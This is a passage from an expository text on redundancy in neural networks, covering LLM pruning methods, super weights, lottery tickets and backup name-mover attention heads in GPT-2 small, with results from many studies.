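Real inputs differ greatly in size, however. A weight of 0.1 on an input of about 50 contributes 5, while a weight of 1 on an input of about 1 contributes only 1, yet magnitude pruning would remove the first. *Wanda*, the method introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), corrects for this by scoring each weight as

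$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ measures the size of input $j$ over sample text. Wanda zeroes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged.

*SparseGPT*, which Frantar and Alistarh introduced in 2023, also adjusts the weights that remain. It runs sample text through the model and records the inputs $X$ that reach a layer with weights $W$. It then looks for a sparse matrix $\hat W$ that turns those inputs into nearly the same outputs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, write the goal as

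$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert (W-\hat W)X\rVert_F^2$$

where $\hat W$ may have only a fixed number of nonzero entries. The expression is the sum of the squared differences between the old outputs and the new ones.

Two inputs are enough to show how the adjustment works. Suppose a layer computes $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Removing the second weight leaves a mean squared error of 0.25. But $x_1$ already predicts most of $x_2$, so raising the first weight from 1 to 1.45 cuts the error to about 0.05. With more inputs, the error after removing weight $w_q$ and making the best possible adjustment to the others is

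$$w_q^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x_q-\hat x_q)^2\big]$$

where $\hat x_q$ is the best linear prediction of $x_q$ from the other inputs. Wanda ranks weights as if $\hat x_q$ were always zero, and magnitude pruning also ignores differences in the size of the inputs. With adjustment, even a large weight is cheap to remove if the other inputs carry the same information.

When every output loses the same inputs, as happens when one removes whole neurons, the best new weights have an exact formula. Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, use

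$$\hat W_P = (X_P^\top X_P)^{-1}X_P^\top X W$$

where each row of $X$ now holds the inputs for one token and $X_P$ keeps only the columns of the surviving neurons. SparseGPT usually removes different weights for different outputs. Each output would then need its own matrix inverse, so SparseGPT approximates the solution.

This adjustment can also rescale the remaining weights when the network averages redundant inputs. If 100 inputs carry nearly the same signal with equal weights, removing 50 of them halves the sum, and the least-squares solution roughly doubles the remaining weights.

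### Is half of a model removable?

Randrianantenaina and colleagues compared several methods on OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights. The intact model has a perplexity of 14.61 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The pruned versions had these perplexities:

| Method | 50% sparsity | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1,818 | 8,692 | 9,592 | 16,000 | 27,000 |
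| Wanda | 18.39 | 26.54 | 101.0 | 2,805 | 13,000 |
| SparseGPT | 17.43 | 22.06 | 49.91 | 954.6 | 6,416 |
| ETAPS | 14.84 | 16.70 | 20.26 | 29.40 | 54.64 |

At 50 percent sparsity, Wanda's perplexity is about one hundredth that of magnitude pruning. Neither method changes the surviving weights, so the gap comes entirely from which half they remove. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights, which helps little at 50 percent sparsity but more at higher levels. By 80 percent, SparseGPT fails too.

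The pruning method ETAPS removes weights in 8 or 32 stages. Between stages it trains a small selection of the remaining weights, using about 67 million tokens of text in total. Ranking weights by size alone, with the same stages and training, gave a perplexity of 17.62 at 50 percent sparsity, compared with 1,818 for removing small weights in one step. So a poor criterion for choosing weights can look almost as good as SparseGPT if the network can recover between stages.

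These are single runs. They also don't include random removal, so they can't show whether magnitude pruning does better than chance on this model.

OPT-1.3B is an extreme case. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B gave a perplexity of 17.29 with magnitude pruning and 7.26 with Wanda. For LLaMA-2-70B, magnitude pruning gave 4.98 and Wanda 3.98. Randrianantenaina and colleagues measured 3.32 for the intact 70B model, so even Wanda lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 17 percent, which would not happen if the removed weights were idle.

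Randrianantenaina and colleagues tested more directly how much repair contributes by running their method on LLaMA-2-7B with and without the training between stages. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.47. At 50 percent sparsity, perplexity was 8.31 without the training and 6.66 with it. At 90 percent sparsity, the training reduced perplexity from 463 to 20.98. This improvement came from training about 20 million values, equal to 0.3 percent of the number of prunable weights in the model.

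Some of the repaired network's recovery probably comes from fitting the new training text, rather than from preserving what the original network computed. That text came from C4, a large collection of web pages. The intact model predicted C4 less well than WikiText-2, with a perplexity of 7.26 on C4 and 5.47 on WikiText-2. At 90 percent sparsity, the repaired model predicted C4 better, with a perplexity of 17.39 compared with 20.98 on WikiText-2.

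Quite different selections of weights can work equally well once training has adapted them. When ETAPS ranked weights across the whole of LLaMA-2-7B at 90 percent sparsity, one weight matrix kept 42 percent of its weights and another kept 0.1 percent. Making every matrix keep 10 percent instead gave practically the same perplexity, 20.88. A weight's survival therefore doesn't show that the network needed that particular weight.

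With nine tenths of its weights removed, the model had a perplexity of 21, but its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 60.2 percent to 38.8, where guessing would score about 36. Removing whole neurons and attention heads seems to do even more damage. When Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues pruned Qwen3-32B this way and adjusted the neurons' outgoing weights by least squares, its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 15.2 at 50 percent sparsity and to 370 at 90 percent.

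### Neurons and heads

For neurons, there is a comparison with random removal. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied versions of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics or programming. They scored each MLP neuron by how much more active it was on the model's own task than on dialogue and reading questions, in units of the neuron's standard deviation. They then removed between 5 and 35 percent of the neurons, starting with the lowest scores. At every level and in all four models, this did less damage than removing the same number at random. (They tried two random selections.)

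The 7-billion-weight mathematics model answered 94.5 percent of a set of school problems correctly when intact, and 92.2 percent without the lowest-scoring tenth of its neurons. Removing roughly the highest-scoring tenth made its performance collapse completely. If the neurons were interchangeable, the two removals would have had similar effects. The collapse doesn't prove that the highest-scoring neurons specialize in mathematics, because removing neurons that every task needs would also ruin the mathematics score.

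Two studies found a similar unevenness among attention heads in 2019. Michel and colleagues, as described earlier, could remove many heads from a trained model, though not nearly all. Voita and colleagues attached a switch to each head of a translation model and trained the switches with a penalty for every head left on. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review both studies and conclude that most heads are expendable even though individual heads have recognizable functions. For example, heads that attended to rare words were essential for unusual inputs. A head's average attention weight was a poor guide to its importance.

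The distinct functions found among the surviving heads would be unexpected if heads were noisy estimators of the same thing, because the survivors should then look like a random sample of the original heads. The result is consistent with specialized heads surrounded by idle ones, but it is equally consistent with spare copies, because a penalty on the number of heads would remove every copy but one. Voita's method also removes heads while the model is training, so the survivors may have acquired or sharpened some of their functions during pruning.

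More recent models show the same unevenness. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, switched off each head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in turn and measured the loss on reasoning problems. A small number of heads, mainly in layers 11 to 14 and at the two ends of the network, mattered far more than the rest. Most heads in layers 15 to 27 made almost no difference. Importance was more evenly spread in Mistral-7B. Because they removed heads one at a time, some heads that seemed unimportant could still be copies or backups.

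They then used these measurements to prune individual weights, multiplying each weight's size by a factor between 1 and 10 that depended on the importance of its head. At 20 percent sparsity, Llama-3 pruned this way answered 70.8 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 43.9 percent when pruned with Wanda. On school mathematics, Wanda did better, with 72.1 percent against 65.4 percent. Which weights can be removed seems to depend on the task. But some of the variation may be noise, since Wanda scored only 59.5 percent on mathematics at 10 percent sparsity, even though it had removed fewer weights.

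### What average scores hide

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues reported that pruned image classifiers with nearly unchanged overall accuracy did much worse on a small group of images, many of them rare or atypical.

Language models that write out long chains of reasoning fail in a different way. Nguyen and colleagues pruned several of these with SparseGPT and gave them up to 16,384 tokens per problem. They looked at mathematics problems that the intact model could solve, so that any failure came from the pruning. For a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, the results were:

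| Outcome | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

In almost all of the additional failures, the model did not stop before reaching the token limit. At 60 percent sparsity, 41 percent of the unfinished attempts already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then continued, often repeating itself, until it ran out of tokens. At that sparsity, quadrupling the token limit barely reduced the number of unfinished attempts on a harder set of competition problems.

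Nguyen and colleagues tested whether pruning had damaged the model's ability to recognize when to stop, rather than its ability to reason, as accuracy alone would suggest. They gave the pruned model a chain of reasoning written by the intact model, up to the point where the intact model stopped. At 60 percent sparsity, the pruned model gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability of 0.92, so it could still recognize a finished argument but was much less likely to produce one. At 70 percent, the probability fell to 0.04, so the stopping signal itself had weakened.

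They also found a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes attempts that finish from attempts that loop. Adding a vector in this direction while the model ran, without changing any weights, made it finish more often and raised its accuracy. Much of the lost performance was therefore still available in the pruned network, so a low score after pruning doesn't reliably measure how much of the computation is gone.

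Siam and colleagues observed a more extreme version of this in their mathematics model. With 25 percent of its neurons removed, the model still answered 82.9 percent of problems correctly, but 45.7 percent of its outputs fell into loops or never ended. With 30 percent removed, 99.7 percent of outputs failed this way, but accuracy was still 68.7 percent because the scoring counted a correct answer even if the model then repeated itself. Fine-tuning the model pruned by 25 percent reduced these failures to 5.9 percent and raised accuracy to 86.1 percent.

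### Super weights

All these methods remove large numbers of weights. In some models, removing one is enough to destroy performance. Yu and colleagues, who discovered such weights, called them *super weights*. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment by zeroing weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published:

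| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite |

Super weights have no effective substitute anywhere in the network, whereas the four neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama could compensate for one another. Removing a random 1 percent of Mistral's weights would leave its single super weight in place 99 times out of 100.

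Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights in certain MLP matrices of five other models, and found no measurable effect. Some of these weights were larger than the ones that wrecked OLMo-1B. They infer that size alone doesn't identify super weights, which seems right, and that the phenomenon doesn't occur in every language model, which is harder to establish from this evidence. Yu and colleagues found their weights by looking for unusually large spikes in the network's internal activity, and nobody searched the five other models for spikes. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which did collapse. The method of selection may explain the difference better than the models do. (The paper is also inconsistent about OLMo. Its methods section describes choosing the weights by size, while its results attribute them to the published positions.)

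*BERT Busters* (2021) disabled the scale factors and offsets that BERT applies to a few dimensions of its internal vectors. These make up less than 0.001 percent of the model's weights, but disabling them made its predictions much worse. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect on average across 1,000 selections. A scale factor multiplies one dimension for every token, so it has far more influence than a typical weight in a large matrix.

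But a super weight may not compute much. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine positions produced the largest spikes for all 1,000 text samples they tried. A spike that appears regardless of the text can't carry much information about it. Like Qin and colleagues' four neurons, the weight may instead supply a constant that later layers rely on.

The size of the damage also depends on how it is measured. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose by a factor of more than 4,000, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, where guessing would score about 25 percent. The test only requires the model to score the right answer above a few fixed alternatives, which the damaged model could often still do.

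### Averaging, copies and idle parts

Suppose a layer has 100 units and removing 50 of them does little harm. The removed units might have been idle and the other 50 essential. The layer might have had two copies of each of 50 functions, and the pruning might have removed one copy of each. Or the layer might have averaged 100 independent estimates. The pruning result is much the same in all three cases.

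Removing random halves as well would help to tell these possibilities apart, as explained earlier. Another test is to swap the halves, restoring the 50 expendable units and removing the other 50. The layer then fails completely if the restored units were idle, but works as well as it did with the other half if they were copies or members of an average.

Siam and colleagues came close to such a swap when they removed the highest-scoring neurons. All the neurons that careful pruning would have discarded first remained, but they couldn't keep the model working. This is evidence against a uniform average, and it means the low-scoring neurons weren't full copies of the high-scoring ones. But the network could still have copies within its highest-scoring tenth. A true copy of a neuron that is active on mathematics would be equally active on it, so removing neurons by score would tend to remove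 both.

Comparing pruning with and without repair helps show whether the removed weights were idle, because removing idle weights requires no repair. LLaMA-2-7B became clearly worse when it lost half its weights without any retraining, so that half wasn't entirely idle. However, repair can't be used to distinguish copies from averages, because either can give a layer inputs that predict one another, and SparseGPT's adjustment uses this predictability whatever its source.

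Standby backups are the hardest kind of redundancy to detect by pruning, because a good pruning method will remove them along with the idle parts. The pruned model would score as well as before, but it would no longer keep working if it lost the component they back up.

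## Lottery tickets

Pruning starts with a network that has already learned its task. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the sparse network that remains could have learned the task by itself. Earlier attempts to train such networks from new random weights had given lower accuracy. Frankle and Carbin got much better results by resetting each surviving weight to its value before training.

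They call a subnetwork that succeeds in this way a *winning ticket*, because its random starting values happened to be good ones for training. To state their hypothesis exactly, let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights of the full network, and let $m$ be a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep. Suppose that the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$, and that the masked network, trained alone from $m \odot \theta_0$, does so at step $j'$ with accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which

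$$j' \le j, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \lVert m\rVert_0 \ll |\theta|$$

where $\lVert m\rVert_0$ is the number of weights kept and $|\theta|$ is the total number. In words, a small part of the network can learn the task at least as well and as quickly as the whole.

### Train, prune, reset, retrain

Frankle and Carbin looked for tickets by *iterative magnitude pruning*. They trained the full network, removed the smallest weights (about 20 percent), reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. Ordinary pruning keeps the trained values instead. Each further round removed about 20 percent of the weights that were left, so about 21 percent remained after seven rounds and about 3.5 percent after fifteen.

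The simplest network in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. With 21 percent of its weights, it reached its lowest held-out loss 38 percent sooner than the full network. With 13.5 percent, its accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and with 3.6 percent, it was about the same. Three convolutional networks with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights gained more on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their best tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks, and tickets with more than 2 percent of the weights were still more accurate.

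As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. The digit network then fell below its original accuracy with 21 percent of its weights left, while the ticket did so only at 2.9 percent. The pattern of connections alone therefore can't explain the result. The ticket's starting values also weren't close to their trained values, since those weights moved further during training than the network's other weights.

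### Larger networks need a later start

The method was less reliable in deeper networks. Frankle and Carbin could find tickets in them only by lowering the learning rate or raising it gradually at the start of training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, then compared tickets with two controls under standard training settings. The table gives accuracy in percent:

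| Network | Full network | Mask with original starting weights | Same mask, new random weights | Weights removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

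Only the digit network had a winning ticket. In the other four, the original starting weights were at most 0.3 points better than new random ones.

The remedy was *rewinding*, which resets the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training instead of from before it. For ResNet-20, 0.8 percent of the way through training was late enough, and for ResNet-50 it was 5.5 percent. An earlier version of the work, *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), reports that ResNet-50 could lose 70 percent of its weights this way without any loss of accuracy. (Strictly, a rewound subnetwork hasn't won a lottery, because its starting values are no longer random, but later work often calls it a ticket anyway.)

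To find out why rewinding helps, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of the same subnetwork on the same data in different random orders, then blended their final weights in various proportions. At the highest sparsities, the subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when the blends were about as accurate as the two copies. This suggests that a ticket works once its starting point largely determines which solution training reaches, regardless of data order.

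Rewinding makes the word "alone" less appropriate, because the weights that pruning will later discard are active during the first training steps and influence how the remaining weights change. The mask also comes from training the full network to the end.

### What a ticket inherits

*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) found that a ticket mostly relearns the solution of the pruned network that supplied its mask. In ResNet-50 with 80 percent of the weights removed, a rewound ticket reached 75.75 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.75 percent for the full network. A sparse network trained from random weights reached about 70.7 percent, and an ordinary smaller network with roughly as many weights as the ticket reached 71.95 percent. The ticket started in the same region of weight space as the pruned solution and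 learned a very similar function. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) calls this the "regurgitating tickets" interpretation, and infers that building a ticket requires prior knowledge of a dense solution.

The order of neurons helps explain why a mask fails with new random weights. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change what the network computes, so two networks with different starting weights may learn similar features in differently numbered neurons, and a mask made for one will cut the wrong connections in the other. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this by training two full networks, pairing neurons that responded similarly to the same images, and rearranging one network's mask to fit the other. The rearranged mask consistently gave higher accuracy than the original, especially at high sparsity, though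 it still needed rewinding to work well. Which weights belong to a ticket therefore depends partly on the arbitrary numbering of neurons.

Researchers hoped lottery tickets would reduce the compute needed for training, but this has largely failed. Finding tickets by iterative pruning requires training a network many times, and Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, report limited progress on finding them before training. They accept that the hypothesis is probably true. They also quote Frankle, who said in 2023 that he didn't think people should still be working on lottery tickets as a research area.

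### Can learn, does use, must use

The lottery ticket experiments support only the claim that a small subnetwork can be trained to do a task. They don't show that the full trained network uses only that subnetwork, or that no other subnetwork would do. Jeffares and van der Schaar make a stronger claim of this kind when they describe the core intuition behind the hypothesis as being that only a small subset of weights is critical for performance.

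That claim can hold for reasons unrelated to how the full network works. A *strong ticket* is a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), researchers have found one inside an untrained Wide ResNet-50 that matches a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, and others have proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork approximating any given target network. This is possible because a large network has so many subnetworks. Even twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and the sum of one of them will almost certainly be within a thousandth of any target in that range. The untrained network contains a good image classifier only as one of the many subnetworks that could be made by removing weights.

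One could test whether a trained network uses only its ticket by removing all the other weights and leaving the ticket's weights at their *trained* values. Retraining the ticket from its starting values instead tests whether the ticket can learn the task on its own. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that training finds a well-initialized subnetwork and trains it, which would make the two tests more closely related, but they describe this conjecture as untested.

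Adnan and colleagues blended the weights of the full network with those of the retrained ticket, correcting the scale of the neurons' activity. The error stayed low throughout the range between them. This is some evidence that the two networks are related, and the ticket may compute something similar to the full network. But the surviving weights also change across this range as the others shrink to zero, so they may be taking over some of the discarded weights' function.

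For the same reason, we can't infer from a ticket whether the full network averages its parts. Suppose the full network averages 100 independent estimates, each with variance 1, for a mean squared error of 0.01. A ticket with room for only five estimates could match it if its own training reduced the variance of each to 0.05. A ticket could just as well contain one of several parallel copies of a mechanism, or the only working mechanism in an otherwise idle network.

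At moderate sparsity, other subnetworks clearly work too. Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-16 could lose up to about 83 percent of its weights at random and still train to within 0.2 points of full accuracy. Two random selections of the remaining 17 percent would share only about a sixth of their weights. For ResNet-20, random removal worked only up to 20 percent. These results are what one would expect if VGG-16 is much larger than CIFAR-10 requires. They don't show that a random sixth of the trained network could do the task, as averaging would predict, because each selection was trained further after the removal.

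At higher sparsities, random selections fail and pruned ones still succeed, so the pruned selection is special, but it needn't be the only one that works. For example, there are about 75 million ways to keep 5 weights out of 100. If a million of them worked, a random choice would still fail almost 99 percent of the time.

### Twenty random tickets

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, argue that pretrained language models have a great many tickets. They studied a stage of training in which a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and the updates make successful attempts more likely. This training can normally change every weight, but they let it change only a random 1 percent. They used small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on tasks in mathematics and sorting names.

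Nearly all of 20 random selections of trainable weights did as well as full training or better, using a learning rate 100 times higher. A further test tried five selections at each percentage of trainable weights. Performance held up reasonably well down to 0.05 percent and fell sharply at 0.01 percent.

Adewuyi and colleagues emphasize how little the selections overlap. For two selections $A$ and $B$, they measure

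$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} \approx 0.005$$

But random sampling alone produces this number. Two random selections of 1 percent share 0.01 percent of all the weights and together cover 1.99 percent, and 0.01/1.99 is about 0.005. The interesting result is that such selections work at all. Each weight had about an 82 percent chance of being frozen in all 20 selections, so there can be very few particular weights, if any, that training has to change.

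The comparison with lottery tickets is limited because Frankle and Carbin set the weights outside the ticket to zero, whereas here the other 99 percent keep their pretrained values and take part in every computation. The experiment therefore shows where one can write an update, not where the computation happens, and there is no reason to think any of these selections could do the task alone. LLaMA-2-7B scored close to chance on multiple-choice tests after losing 90 percent of its weights, even with some repair.

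A network can have no redundancy and still allow the same update to be made almost anywhere. Suppose its output is the product of 100 factors. Doubling any one factor doubles the output, so the same update can be made in 100 separate places. But every factor is essential, because setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero.

The result also doesn't rule out localized mechanisms. The trainable weights were chosen at random within each weight matrix, so a neuron with 1,000 incoming weights would typically have about ten trainable ones. If a single neuron or head were responsible for some skill, nearly every random selection could still modify it. But training a random selection worked better than training the same number of weights in only the first layer or only the last, so their location makes some difference.

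Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result geometrically. They argue that each small update affects the model's answers through only a few independent directions, which they estimate at about 44 for one model and task. If each direction involves many weights, a random selection of far more than 44 weights can approximate the update that full training would make. The explanation is plausible, but they assume, rather than show, that influence is spread over many weights. Even if they are right, two weights that can influence an output in the same direction aren't necessarily spare copies of each other or separate estimates of the same quantity.

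### Tickets as patterns of features

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) examines what a ticket preserves if its particular weights matter so little, using networks small enough to read directly. The task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables satisfies a formula. The formula has several *clauses*, each containing four variables, and is satisfied if all the variables in at least one clause are true.

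A matrix $C_0$ first mixes the variables together, and a layer of neurons with weights $W_1$ reads the mixture. The individual weights in $W_1$ look meaningless, but the product

$$C_1 = W_1 C_0$$

shows how strongly each neuron responds to each original variable. After training, recognizable patterns appear in it. A neuron that favors the answer yes often has four positive entries for the variables in a clause, so with a suitable threshold it detects when all four are true. A neuron that favors no has one positive and three negative entries. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns *codes*. One neuron can hold codes for several clauses, and several neurons can hold a code for the same clause.

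Each entry of $C_1$ combines many weights, so removing weights changes all of a neuron's codes rather than deleting only some of them. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore define a ticket as a set of neuron-clause pairs where the starting pattern is already close to a useful code. Different masks can produce the same set.

One of their runs tested whether the full network uses only its ticket. The trained network was 97.8 percent accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of the weights in $W_1$, at their trained values, reduced accuracy to 72.5 percent. Resetting that quarter to its starting values raised accuracy to 85.6 percent even before retraining, and retraining brought it to 96.3 percent. These weights could therefore learn the task almost perfectly on their own, but they did much worse when cut out of the trained network. The other three quarters clearly contributed to the trained network's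 accuracy, although some of the drop may have come from thresholds that no longer suited the smaller inputs, a familiar problem with zeroing.

The retrained ticket typically kept the kind of code each clause needed, but often held it on a different neuron than the full network did. Training sometimes moved a code away from a neuron that already had several, where the codes would have interfered with one another.

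The choice of mask still mattered in small networks. In one comparison of sparse networks with 32 neurons and half of the possible weights in $W_1$, those with random masks had an average accuracy of 73.6 percent. Tickets, which used masks taken from a trained network and weights reset to their starting values, averaged 76.7 percent, close to the full network's 77.1. Before retraining, both kinds of mask left about 37 percent of all places within one wrong sign of a suitable code, which made them promising starting points. Among the places where each network's final codes later formed, the proportion was 69 percent for the tickets and 55 percent for the random masks. In networks of 128 to 256 neurons, the method of choosing a ticket made little difference to accuracy.

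Bebchuk and Shavit compare their result to a cancer treatment that works in mice, and don't claim that the same codes exist in larger networks. In the toy model, the computation is localized in that particular neurons detect particular clauses, but which neuron detects which clause isn't fixed. Several neurons with a code for the same clause might be parallel copies, each sufficient alone, or each might contribute partial evidence that must be summed at the output. Measuring how these neurons interact in the trained network could distinguish the two possibilities, but retraining a ticket can't, because the remaining neurons can adapt.

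## Backup attention heads

Ablation can show how the original network compensates for losing a part because it leaves the weights unchanged, whereas retraining a lottery ticket changes them. The most closely studied case of compensation after ablation involves about a dozen attention heads in GPT-2 small. This case is also the strongest evidence that a network can hold redundant versions of a localized mechanism.

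### Mary, John and the name movers

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task *indirect object identification*. They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 percent of the time. The correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

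One way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 heads form a circuit that works roughly this way. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a final group of heads, the *name movers*, away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

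To find the heads that directly favor the correct name, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They kept the other heads fixed and recorded the change in the logit difference. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) had large positive direct effects. On average, these heads gave the correct name 59 percent of their attention. The researchers also calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

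This account of the circuit predicts a specific mistake. If an extra sentence repeats "Mary" as well, discarding repeated names no longer singles out the right answer. When Wang and colleagues added such a sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When they measured direct effects again after the ablation, heads that had previously contributed little were now the main contributors. They named eight of these heads *backup name movers*, using an arbitrary cutoff and excluding heads that already belonged to other groups.

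In the intact network, only four of the eight backups behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two favor "John", the wrong answer.

None of the backups seems to be a complete replacement. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept only the circuit's heads working and removed heads one at a time. After they removed the three name movers, the logit difference was 2.11. Removing six of the backups in turn lowered it to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81, a drop of between 0.12 and 0.42 for each backup.

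Gong and colleagues measured the same heads in the full model, using one sentence template and replacing outputs with zeros instead of means. The intact logit difference was 2.57, and removing heads lowered it by these amounts:

| Heads removed | Separate losses added together | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

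Removing all eleven heads together increased the loss by 1.9 times the sum of the increases from removing each head separately. For a random set of eleven heads, the increases were approximately additive. The interaction between the name movers as a group and the backups as a group is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is larger than the increase from removing either group alone.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) found an even larger interaction. On one template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350, but removing both lowered it by 1.869, a little over 1 more than the sum of the separate effects. Averaged over eight wordings, the interaction was about 1.1 with mean ablation and 1.3 with zero ablation, so it doesn't depend on one choice of sentence or replacement value.

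According to Gong and colleagues, the three name movers together contributed 2.52 directly to the logit difference in the intact network, and the eight backups contributed 0.57. After the name movers were ablated, the backups' direct contribution rose to 1.68. Head 10.6 is a typical example. In the intact network, it already gave the correct name 29 percent of its attention but contributed only +0.07. After the ablation, it contributed +0.21, while a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero.

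Gong and colleagues tested whether this response affects the output by removing the name movers and fixing the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

### Finding backups by what they do after a failure

Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, scores each head by how much the effect of ablating it grows once a chosen set of heads $S$ is gone. Let $z$ be the list of logits for all tokens, with subscripts showing which heads are missing. The score of head $u$ is

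$$\text{score}(u) = V(z_S - z_{S,u}) - V(z_{\text{intact}} - z_u)$$

The function $V$ measures the size of a change $d$ in the logits:

$$V(d) = \sum_i p_i\,(d_i - \bar d)^2, \qquad \bar d = \sum_i p_i d_i$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$. The method averages $V$ over many sentences. Adding the same amount to every logit gives $V = 0$, as it should. Changes to very improbable tokens count for little. The score requires no knowledge of the correct answer.

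An idle head scores zero because removing it never has an effect. A head that matters equally in both situations also scores zero because the subtraction cancels its effect. A backup head has a positive score.

Gong and colleagues' proof that a perfect backup can look exactly like an idle head in the intact network uses a version of the standby-backup equation, in which the strength of the correct signal is

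$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they aren't, and $b$ is the activation of a backup. An idle head has the same activation but doesn't appear in the formula. When $q = 1$, the formula equals 1 whatever $b$ is, so removing or slightly changing the backup has no effect, just as with the idle head. When $q = 0$, the formula equals $b$, so the backup supplies the whole signal.

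To test the method on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the remaining 141 heads by score. They summarized the ranking with *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a head picked at random from the eight known backups scores higher than one picked at random from the other 133 heads. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

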